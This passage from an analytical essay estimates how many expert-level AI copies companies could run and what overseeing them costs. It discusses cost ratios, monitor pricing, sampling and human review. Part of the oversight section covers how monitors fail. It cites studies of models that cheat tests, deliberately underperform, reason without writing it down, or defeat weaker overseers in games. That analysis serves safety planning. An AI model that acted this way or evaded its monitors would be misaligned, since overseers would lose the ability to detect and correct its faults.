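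- Averages that a few huge results dominate. The mean of all the results in the LessWrong post, which cover many different years, is 2.8 billion AGIs. Without the ten highest and ten lowest, it is 61 million.
- Multipliers that describe a different situation. The same post raises its 61 million to 1.5 billion by assuming that AGIs work around the clock, that four projects build them, and that developers move all their training chips to inference. The last step doubles the workforce, but only if the developers stop training new models.

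## Judging whether top ability arrives as few costly systems or many cheap ones

Several of the larger workforce counts are based on the expectation that once a company has trained the first expert-level AI, it can immediately run an enormous number of copies on the chips used for training. Dario Amodei put the number at millions, and Holden Karnofsky's assumptions gave several hundred million copies working for a year. On this view, expert ability is plentiful from the start because the company already owns the chips it needs.

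The expectation holds only if each copy uses a modest amount of computation. That assumption was natural while models improved mainly through training, but it fails if a model reaches expert level only by reasoning for hours or making hundreds of attempts at each task.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* that the first systems to outperform top human experts might be few. OpenAI's o3 had already shown that a model could get better results by using very large amounts of test-time compute. If extra inference can replace training, even inefficiently, a company can reach expert level sooner by paying a high price for each task, and that price would limit how many such systems run at first.

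Greenblatt illustrates this with an AI that arrives in about three years and costs ten times as much as a human expert for the same work:

$15 million of computation an hour ÷ $300 an hour for an expert ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents

For $15 million an hour, a company could hire 50,000 human experts. If an AI costs ten times as much per hour as an expert, the same budget runs 5,000 AIs at a time. Each AI can also work about four times as many hours as a person.

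Greenblatt got the $15 million by assuming that OpenAI's spending on computation, then about $5 billion a year or $570,000 an hour, would triple every year. That assumption has held up well, since two triplings give $5.1 million an hour and OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, or $5.7 million an hour. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $4.6 million an hour. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, so it would reach $15 million an hour in about ten months.

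At Anthropic's present spending, the same formula gives about 6,100 human equivalents, but running them would take all the company's chips and leave none for training and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computation for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. If workers ran on 40% of the chips, about inference's share of that spending, there would be about 2,400 human equivalents.

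The result of the calculation depends most on the 10, which Greenblatt chose as an illustration and did not measure. The table changes only that number.

| Cost of the AI relative to an expert | Human equivalents for $15 million an hour |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 20,000 |
| The same | 200,000 |
| 10% | 2 million |
| 3% | 6.7 million |
| 0.1% | 200 million |

The same formula can therefore give either the older expectation or Greenblatt's, depending on the cost ratio. Redwood Research's 3% applies to tasks that agents could already do in early 2026, so it is weak evidence about the first AI to outperform top experts, which may need far more computation per task.

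A company might also choose not to run such an AI even when it could. At ten times an expert's cost, one AI costs $3,000 an hour. The same money would pay for more than 800 less capable AI workers at $3.60 an hour, based on Redwood Research's figures. Greenblatt accepts that it could be better to use less inference per task and finish more tasks, depending on how quickly the returns to extra inference diminish.

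### Ord's version

Toby Ord argued in a February 2025 Forethought essay that if a developer improves a model by using 100 times as much inference on each task, the same chips can work on only 1% as many tasks at once.

A developer could instead get the same improvement from about 25 times as much training, by Ord's rule of thumb. Under the Chinchilla recipe, if it uses 25 times as many chips to train the larger model in the same time, it can then run five times as many copies as before. A developer that started with a million copies could therefore run 5 million after the extra training, but only 10,000 if it used extra inference to reach about the same ability. Even with 25 times as many chips, a developer using extra inference could run only 250,000.

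Ord also expects a higher price at the start. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he imagines that transformative AI lies two steps beyond GPT-4, each requiring 100 times as much computation. If the whole improvement has to come from inference, every use costs 10,000 times as much, and a system that would have cost $1 an hour costs $10,000 an hour. Companies would try to move all kinds of jobs to a system at the lower price, but one at the higher price might change very little until it became cheaper.

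The price also determines whether the number of copies can grow by itself. If a system costs much less than the people it could replace, its owner can use the profit to rent more chips and run more copies. A system that costs more than those people earns no such profit, which Ord sees as an advantage because researchers could study it before it spread.

A new AI ability can be expensive when it first appears. OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI. Ord believes a person would solve one for less than $5, which makes o3 more than 600 times as expensive. But a ten-year-old can solve these puzzles in a couple of minutes, so the ratio may be very different for work that needs an expert.

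### How long the expensive period would last

Greenblatt and Ord both expect the initial price to fall. Greenblatt notes that a year and a half after GPT-4's training, GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and perhaps roughly as capable. That is about a 20-fold fall each year, though Greenblatt admits to picking a striking case. If the price fell 50-fold a year, the 20,000 human equivalents would become a million after one year.

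The table applies several rates of cost decline to Greenblatt's example, holding the company's spending constant. For each rate, it shows how long the AI takes to become as cheap as a person, which requires a tenfold fall in cost, and how long the company takes to reach a million human equivalents.

| Yearly fall in cost | Basis | Months to human cost | Months to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | 17 | 29 |
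| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 11 | 18 |
| 50-fold | Greenblatt's assumption | 7 | 12 |
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, just after a new score | 6 | 11 |

When asked how long the expensive period would last, Greenblatt said three months or less seemed plausible. A tenfold drop in cost in three months is equivalent to 10,000-fold a year, far faster than any rate in the table. Costs could fall that fast only if the new AIs sped up the research that makes AI cheaper.

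A formula of Greenblatt's gives a way to check this. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to separate the effects of labour and chips:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

Suppose a company has 2,000 human researchers and enough chips to run Greenblatt's 20,000 human equivalents. If it gives half the chips to AI researchers, it has six times as much labour but half as much computation for experiments. Progress then runs at 6^0.55 × 0.5^0.45, or about twice the old speed, and no other split does noticeably better. If costs fall in step with software progress, doubling the speed turns a 13-fold yearly fall into a 169-fold one, and the AI becomes as cheap as a person after about five months. As the AI gets cheaper, the company can also run more AI researchers on the same chips, which shortens the time to a little over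 three months, close to Greenblatt's guess.

The result relies on an optimistic assumption about how well research divides among many workers. Bogaart and colleagues summarise an argument by Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, that models of this kind leave out the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work. If 10,000 AI researchers mostly duplicate each other's ideas or wait for the same experiment, the expensive period will last longer.

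METR tentatively credited AI with 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to add computing power for research as its researchers became more productive. The more the acceleration depends on computing power, the less a sudden supply of AI researchers would shorten the period when top ability is expensive. The evidence fits a period of a few months to a year and a half better than one of a few weeks or a decade.

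One commenter argued that a three-month period would make little strategic difference. Greenblatt disagreed, because the price of an expert-level system would soon buy a better one. Suppose costs fall 100-fold, so that expert-level work costs 10% of what a person charges. The company could then spend its $15 million an hour on 2 million expert-level systems, or on 20,000 copies of a stronger system that each cost as much as an expert-level copy used to. The most capable systems would still be scarce, even though expert-level ones had become plentiful.

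### When abilities are uneven

"Human equivalents" is a misleading unit for an AI that is much better at some parts of a job than at others. Another commenter suggested that by the time AI is 10% better than people at slow conceptual work, it might be 1,000% better at work that rewards speed and many parallel attempts. Greenblatt replied that the count is still a valid minimum once the AI outperforms experts at everything, because each human equivalent could then replace an expert in any role.

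Earlier systems do not meet that condition. Suppose 90% of a research job is coding and running experiments, which AI does for 3% of the human cost, and the other 10% is deciding what to try, which costs ten times as much with AI as with a person. The overall cost ratio is:

0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 1.03

At Greenblatt's figure of $15 million an hour, the company gets about 195,000 human equivalents, and 97% of its computation goes to decisions, which are a tenth of the work. If people did this part instead, the same chips could do the AI's share of 7.4 million such jobs, but the company would need 740,000 people to make the decisions. Neither the 195,000 nor the 7.4 million measures how much research the company could finish.

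### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The clearest example of top ability in 2026 used many copies at a high total cost. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents proved that it can, 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. The agents used an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and wrote about 130 billion output tokens.

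OpenAI's executives said the cost was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, excluding input tokens. The internal model may have cost more or less to run than Astra.

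If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 agent-hours. On that assumption, each generated about 41 tokens per second, an ordinary speed for a commercial model, and cost about $7.40 an hour, or 2.5% of Greenblatt's figure of $300 an hour for a human expert.

The size of an AI workforce looks very different when the unit is a finished result. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI spends about $500 million on computation in 88 hours. Even if all of that went to efforts costing $6.5 million each, it could run fewer than 80 at once. The same computation would amount to hundreds of thousands of workers if we counted agents, but only a few dozen research projects if we counted problems.

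The cost ratio can't be calculated from this run, because nobody knows what a team of people would have charged for the proof or whether they would have found one. An hour of an agent's time may also be worth far less than an hour of a mathematician's. The run does fit Greenblatt's expectation in one respect, since the result took a very large amount of test-time compute on a model that few people could use.

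A related result cost far less, about $37,000 at the same hourly cost. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction, and showed that these equations can also break down. OpenAI then gave this solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, so part of the larger result depended on it. The two major results came from one effort but differed in cost by a factor of about 175, so it is unsafe to treat either figure as the price of top ability.

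### Spending by OpenAI's researchers

A second test is how much OpenAI's own researchers use agents. By Willison's reading of OpenAI's chart, the median researcher's daily use, at list prices, was near zero in February 2026, about $50 in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. Epoch AI found that the researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. A year of monthly doubling would multiply the median by 4,096, to about $2.5 million a day, so that rate cannot last long.

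The trend shows that a leading company will pay a great deal for AI research work. At $300 an hour, a researcher costs $2,400 for an eight-hour day. The median researcher's agents cost a quarter of that $2,400, and the agents of a researcher at the 90th percentile cost more than $7,000, nearly three times the $2,400.

Spending on agents can rise because researchers run more of them, even if each agent costs the same. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 times as long as its people worked. Agent time therefore at least roughly tripled while the median researcher's spending quadrupled, which suggests that most of the growth in spending came from running more agents.

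That comparison is rough because the running time is a total for the organisation, while the spending figures describe the median researcher and a heavy user. If OpenAI published its total spending on agents, outsiders could divide it by the total hours and see whether the cost of an agent-hour was rising.

### Training computation in 2026

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. The compute figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

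Counting copies of a model from the chips used in training, the old method, is less reliable when a company trains its leading model on a small part of its chips, because the number of copies then depends on how it uses the rest. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s. Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 40 times as many.

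The disclosure does not directly show how much inference an expert-level task needs, because a model trained with little compute can still reason for a long time. The very best models may also be exceptions. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's smaller Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters, down from an earlier guess of 650 billion. If that is right, each of their tokens takes about 30% less arithmetic than Nesov had thought.

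According to IT之家, McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. This explanation may matter more than the low figure itself, because better algorithms can lower the cost of running a model as well as training it. That supports the view that an expensive period would be short. But this is a company's account of its own work, and training efficiency can improve without an equal improvement in inference efficiency.

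### Scarcity by cost, by shortage and by choice

A system may have few users for reasons unrelated to its running cost. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. PitchBook's sample task cost $1.20 with the later Mythos 5, so price alone would not keep many buyers away from a model of this kind. The small number of organisations with access to the preview is therefore not evidence for Greenblatt's argument.

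Unreleased models are also scarce at least partly by choice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, charted the company's progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Greenblatt was right that stronger systems would exist while the previous level was on sale to the public, but the charts do not show that high running costs kept these three models from release.

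On 7 August, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required its staff to run the model in more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers used the freed chips to run other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. By these percentages, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips. Such a restriction reduces the number of top systems and increases the number of weaker ones, even if running costs stay the same.

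Chips can also run short. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough computing capacity to meet demand, despite planned investment of nearly $700 billion for the year. A provider short of chips may limit its customers' use without raising its price. Greenblatt's calculation leaves out any rise in chip prices from such a shortage. If chips cost twice as much and spending stayed at $15 million an hour, the 20,000 human equivalents would fall to 10,000.

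How scarcity ends depends on which of the three causes is behind it. Cheaper models relieve scarcity caused by high costs, and new chips relieve scarcity caused by a chip shortage. If a developer or government has chosen to limit the number of copies, it can reverse that decision in a day, and the number may then jump from a few hundred to as many as the chips allow.

### Signs to watch

The signs below distinguish the two cases. Their thresholds are rough, and they apply only to work at the highest level AI has reached, since older abilities will nearly always be cheap.

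| Sign | Few costly systems | Many cheap ones |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a finished task at release, relative to an expert | More than 100% | Less than about 10% |
| Size of budget needed for the best results | Far above the usual one | Close to the usual one |
| Time until the same result costs a tenth as much | More than a year | A few months |
| Separate top-level projects a company can run at once | Dozens | Many thousands |
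| Customers' response when access is open | Few buy, because of the price | Demand spreads to ordinary work |

By these signs, top ability in 2026 seems to arrive as many cheap systems for software tasks that people have timed, but closer to a few costly systems for the hardest mathematics. The Navier–Stokes result fits the costly case in its budget and in the number of such projects OpenAI could run, but its cost relative to human experts is unknown.

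Developers may provide better data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they allocate their computation. The second measure would show whether a company is moving chips from training to running AI workers, which could raise the number of copies within days. Neither measure gives the cost of a finished task, so outsiders would still have to test new models on work that humans do at a known price.

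The first sign in the table deserves the most attention. In Greenblatt's formula, the number of human equivalents rises a hundredfold if the cost ratio falls from 10 to 0.1, while a year of spending growth at the current rate raises it only three- or fourfold.

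## Budgeting for oversight as AI workers multiply

A company that runs AI workers also has to check their work. It pays for the checking from the same budget as the work, and often runs it on the same chips, so more checking means fewer workers. The cost of checking depends mostly on whether a model or a person does it.

### What a monitor adds to the bill

A monitor is a model that reads another model's reasoning or actions and flags problems. If it reads some fraction of the worker's tokens, its cost relative to the worker's is:

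monitor's share = fraction of tokens read × monitor's price ÷ worker's price

Suppose an agent writes a million tokens a day at a cost of $10, and a monitor reads all of them for $0.50. The monitor adds 5% to the cost, so a budget for 100 unmonitored agents pays for 95 monitored ones. OpenAI's estimate of about 20% for its own monitoring would fit a monitor that reads everything at a fifth of the agent's price per token. Monitors can read more tokens than the agent writes if they also have to read the files and web pages it used, or if several monitors read the same work.

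A person who reads 20,000 tokens an hour, or about 250 words a minute, needs 50 hours to read one day of the agent's output. At $60 an hour, that costs $3,000, or 300 times as much as the agent. The 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote on the Navier–Stokes problem would take one reader about 3,100 working years. People can read only a tiny part of what agents write and have to rely on other checks for the rest, such as software that verifies a finished proof.

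The same monitor adds a much larger share to the cost of a cheap worker than to the cost of an expensive one:

| Worker's price per million tokens | Monitor reads everything ($0.50) | Person reads 0.1% ($3) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1% | 6% |
| $10 | 5% | 30% |
| $1 | 50% | 300% |

If the most capable AI systems are few and costly to run, monitoring all their output is a minor expense, provided a cheap monitor can follow what they do. With many cheap systems, checking the work can cost more than producing it.

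Reviewing false alarms can cost more than running the monitor. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of those along with 1% of the harmless ones. A person then has about 10,090 flags to review, and fewer than 1 in 100 is real. If each review takes a minute and costs $1, the total is about $10,090, or $112 for each harmful action caught. If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of harmless actions, there would be about 1,090 flags, and review would cost about $12 for each harmful action caught.

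### What a random sample can find

Checking a random sample costs less than checking everything. If the company checks a fraction s of all actions, and a fault occurs n times independently, the chance of seeing it at least once follows the same formula as repeated attempts at a task:

1 − (1 − s)^n

| Share of actions checked | Fault occurs once | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
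| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Checking 1% of actions has a 63% chance of finding a fault that occurs 100 times. If an agent deletes a customer's records once, the same check has a 1% chance of finding the deletion, and only after the records are gone.

The formula assumes that the checker recognises every fault it sees. If it recognises only half, checking 1% of actions works like checking 0.5%, and the chance of finding the repeated fault drops from 63% to 39%. The formula also assumes that the faults are spread out. If all 100 occur in one session and the company samples whole sessions, it has only a 1% chance of seeing any of them.

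The cost of sampling per agent falls as the workforce grows. If a company has ten times as many agents of the same kind, a typical fault will occur ten times as often, so the company can check the same number of actions, now a tenth of the share, and have the same chance of finding the fault. In the table, checking 0.1% of actions for a fault that occurs 1,000 times gives the same 63% chance as checking 1% for one that occurs 100 times.

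### Matching the check to the harm

| Harm | Example | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | Invoices with the wrong date format | Random sample |
| Easy to reverse | A faulty change to a website | Automatic tests, and a way to undo the change |
| Grave and irreversible | Deleting records, sending a large payment | Approval of every such action beforehand |
| Slow to appear | Code that becomes hard to maintain | Occasional thorough review of the whole system |

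Having a person approve every serious action is affordable if there are few of them. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and five are irreversible, a person who spends two minutes on each of those five needs ten minutes, which costs $10. That is as much as the agent costs per day, but far less than the $3,000 it would cost to read all 1,000 actions.

A check is worth making when:

chance of harm × size of the loss × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check

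A check that costs $2 and catches 80% of errors would save an average of $40 on a payment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50,000 error, but only four cents on an invoice with a 1 in 20 chance of an error that costs $1 to fix.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) similarly argues that rules for software agents must make each change take less effort to check as the number of changes rises, because otherwise people under pressure will skip the checks. It recommends automating routine checks and reserving human effort for decisions, which are rare.

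### Reading the worker's reasoning

A monitor can look at what an agent does or at the chain of thought it writes before acting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much the reasoning helps. "Monitorability" here means how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. The study used 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, of three types:

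- In intervention tests, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and see whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- In process tests, a problem has only a few possible solutions, which experts list beforehand, and the monitor has to tell which one the model used.
- In outcome tests, researchers can measure a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

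In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Larger monitors usually did better, and so did monitors that reasoned for longer, especially when they could see the worker's reasoning.

A monitor costs more when it reasons more. If the $0.50 monitor writes one token for every ten it reads, at $3 per million output tokens, it costs another $0.30 a day, and its share rises from 5% to 8%.

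OpenAI also trained models of different sizes and compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasoned for a long time could roughly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The small model needed more inference in total, and OpenAI calls this extra inference a "monitorability tax".

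An invented example shows how the cost of monitoring affects the number of workers. For one task, a large model uses 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, and a small model uses 60,000 tokens at $2.50 per million. Monitoring costs $0.50 per million tokens in both cases.

| | Large model, brief reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | $0.100 | $0.150 |
| Monitor | $0.005 | $0.030 |
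| Total | $0.105 | $0.180 |

The budget for 100 tasks with the large model pays for only 58 with the small one, partly because the monitor has six times as much to read. The extra cost may be worth paying for work that could do serious damage, but probably not for correcting product descriptions.

A company could also pay for extra reasoning only when it is needed, by putting follow-up questions only to agents whose work looks suspicious. When OpenAI asked models about what they had just done, this gave monitors more information, mainly through the reasoning the models wrote before replying. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. It also trained each model in the size comparison only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

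### Later results on monitorability

Later work showed that these measurements can mislead. In the original study, a model seemed to become harder to monitor late in training, on a test of whether it deliberately underperformed. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced this drop to noise. The researchers had run each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept the problems where it seemed to have an effect. But an intervention that does nothing will seem to work about half the time by chance. On those problems, the monitor failed to detect an effect because there was none. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to choose the problems and the remaining 40% to measure the monitor.

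*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) raises the related problem that a monitor can score higher on a common measure of detection without being better at finding answers a hint caused. If a model gives a certain answer 30% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with it, the hint accounts for only 20 of every 50 such answers. A monitor that attributes all 50 to the hint is wrong about the other 30.

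Long reasoning also doesn't guarantee that monitoring will work. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on tasks where the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. A model can write down enough to solve a problem and still leave out something that influenced its answer.

Newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now". OpenAI nevertheless extended monitoring to all customer use of Astra with tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost".

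OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra behaved better in OpenAI's other tests too. But a monitor with less evidence will raise fewer flags, so the flag count alone doesn't show that misbehaviour halved.

### When the monitor is weaker than the worker

A cheap monitor is usually a less capable model than the worker it checks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how much this matters by having models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. It rated the models on the Elo scale.

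They then used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the worker's general ability was 400 points above the overseer's. The estimates were 9.4% for a simulated crisis at an AI company, 10% for finding hidden flaws in code, 13.5% for a party game about deception and 51.7% for judging a debate. The debate figure is barely better than guessing, which would give 50%. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

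These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and a chain helps only when the task gives overseers an advantage over workers of equal ability. Suppose the final worker is 400 points above the first overseer. Without that advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points succeed 24% × 24%, or about 6%. With a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time, and two steps succeed 76% × 76%, or 58%.

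The games were simple, the models were following instructions to act as opponents, and most agents are not trying to defeat their monitor, so the percentages don't measure how often real monitors would fail. The direction of the result matters more for a budget, because a monitor that was good enough for last year's workers may be too weak for this year's.

Whether to buy a stronger monitor depends on the cost of a missed fault. Suppose 1,000 days of agent work contain ten serious faults. A $0.50-a-day monitor catches six of them for $500, and a $5-a-day monitor catches nine for $5,000. The stronger monitor costs $4,500 more and catches three more faults, so it is worth buying if a missed fault costs more than $1,500.

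### Human review when output doubles

Software companies have already had to check much more work with a limited number of people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI tools did not necessarily cause the whole increase. The paper's main estimate is that developers' own use of them raised their monthly pull requests by a factor of about 1.5.

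The number of changes at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an automated AI reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The table scales these figures to a baseline of 100 changes before the increase.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
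| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Many of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month.

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Automated review may have made up for the missing human review, or human review may not have been catching many faults that lead to reverts. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and the revert rate misses many defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain.

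Careful human review would have cost about as much as the AI. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, reached $856 per developer per month. Having an engineer review 44.3 changes for ten minutes each, at $120 an hour, would have cost $886.

People who run many agents also have less of their code reviewed by others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submitted. For people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents do not explain the whole difference.

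More code also leads to a much smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, activity rose by these factors:

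| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither replaces the other well. At a stage where both have equal weight, doubling AI output alone raises the result by 21%, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%, while doubling both AI output and human effort doubles the result.

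The 30% figure does not show how much of the bottleneck is checking, because people also have to decide what to build and when to release it. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and did not cover software that companies make for their own use. Neither their study nor the one by He and colleagues measured how many serious faults got through, or compared different amounts of checking on similar work. The two studies show that human attention ran short, but a company can't use them to work out how much of it to buy.

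### A day's oversight for 100 agents

A company can still calculate the cost of a given plan. Suppose it runs 100 of the $10-a-day agents. A monitor reads all their tokens and flags 0.1% of them. A person reads the flagged tokens and a random 0.1% of all tokens, and spends two minutes per agent approving one irreversible action.

| | Human hours | Cost per day | Cost if tokens were ten times cheaper |
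|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | – | $1,000 | $100 |
| Monitor | – | $50 | $5 |
| Reading flagged work | 5 | $300 | $300 |
| Reading the random sample | 5 | $300 | $300 |
| Approving actions | 3.3 | $200 | $200 |
| Total | 13.3 | $1,850 | $905 |

At the lower token price, $1,850 a day would pay for 1,850 agents with no oversight. With oversight, it would pay for about 256, if the random sample stays the same size and the other checks grow with the number of agents. A tenfold fall in the price of tokens therefore multiplies the supervised workforce by only about 2.6.

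After token prices fell, each additional 100 agents cost $605 a day, of which $500 goes to people who read flags and approve actions. Lowering token prices further would save at most another $105. Halving the number of flags would save $150, as long as the monitor still caught the same faults.

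## Fitting safeguards and rules to each case

A company decides how closely to check its own agents, but it can't control the agents other people run. Rules that apply to everyone have to cover those agents, and how well they can do so depends on how much the system costs. The table compares the two cases at their extremes.

| | Few costly systems | Many cheap ones |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run them | The developer and a few rich customers | Almost anyone, sometimes on their own chips |
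| Sites to watch | Those of a few known companies | Thousands, many of them small |
| Time to study them before wide use | Months, while the price falls | Little or none after release |
| Reasoning to read per decision | Up to billions of tokens | Often a few thousand tokens |
| Effect of one failure | One grave error, perhaps too subtle for anyone to notice | The same error in every copy |

A system moves from the left column to the right as it gets cheaper, which at recent rates could take about a year.

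### When only a few can afford the system

At Greenblatt's illustrative $3,000 an hour, running 100 systems nonstop costs about $2.6 billion a year. Few organisations could pay that, and a government could find those organisations through their accounts and chip orders. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), adds that policymakers could see a demonstration of such a system before it transforms society.

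Testers would also have to pay the high price. A trial of 100 tasks that each take the AI 20 hours would cost $6 million at $3,000 an hour. A cheaper trial with fewer tokens could underestimate what the system can do, since AISI's agents completed much longer tasks when they had more tokens. A government therefore needs either a large testing budget or free access from the developer.

The best system may also be more capable than any model available to check it. Engels and colleagues found that oversight generally fails more often as the gap in capability widens. One response is to use such a system only for work that is much easier to check than to do, such as a mathematical proof that software can verify.

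A developer can use a system for months before anyone outside the company knows it exists. According to Ord, the EU AI Act requires oversight of a powerful model only once the developer places it on the EU market. Outsiders know about the three internal models on Anthropic's charts because Anthropic chose to disclose them. Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

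High running costs also make access unequal. *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, an essay written before the release of OpenAI's o3, points out that a country without enough chips gains little from a model it can freely download. Countries can't stockpile inference as they can oil, so the essay predicts that more governments will want their own data centres.

### Faults that every copy shares

Suppose 10,000 cheap agents pay invoices, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of paying the wrong account. If the errors are independent, the company sees about ten a day and can correct them. But the agents are copies with the same weights, so an unusual invoice format that causes an error in one may cause it in all of them. If such a format reaches all the agents once every 1,000 days, the average is still ten errors a day, but all 10,000 happen at once.

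*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists such correlated failures among the risks of large agent populations. Shared faults also make copies of a model less effective at checking each other's work. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors. Three independent reviewers would together miss only 0.1%. If the reviewers are copies of one model, and half of the errors each misses are ones no copy can detect, the three together still miss about 5%, or 50 times as many.

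A company can reduce this risk by using a different model as the monitor, though two models distilled from the same teacher may miss some of the same problems. It can also give each update to 1% of its agents first, so a new fault affects 100 agents instead of 10,000.

Identical copies make repairs easier, because a developer that corrects its model corrects every copy it serves. The developer cannot correct copies that people have downloaded, so each user of an open-weight model is left with the fault and is responsible for fixing it.

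### Harm from agents acting together

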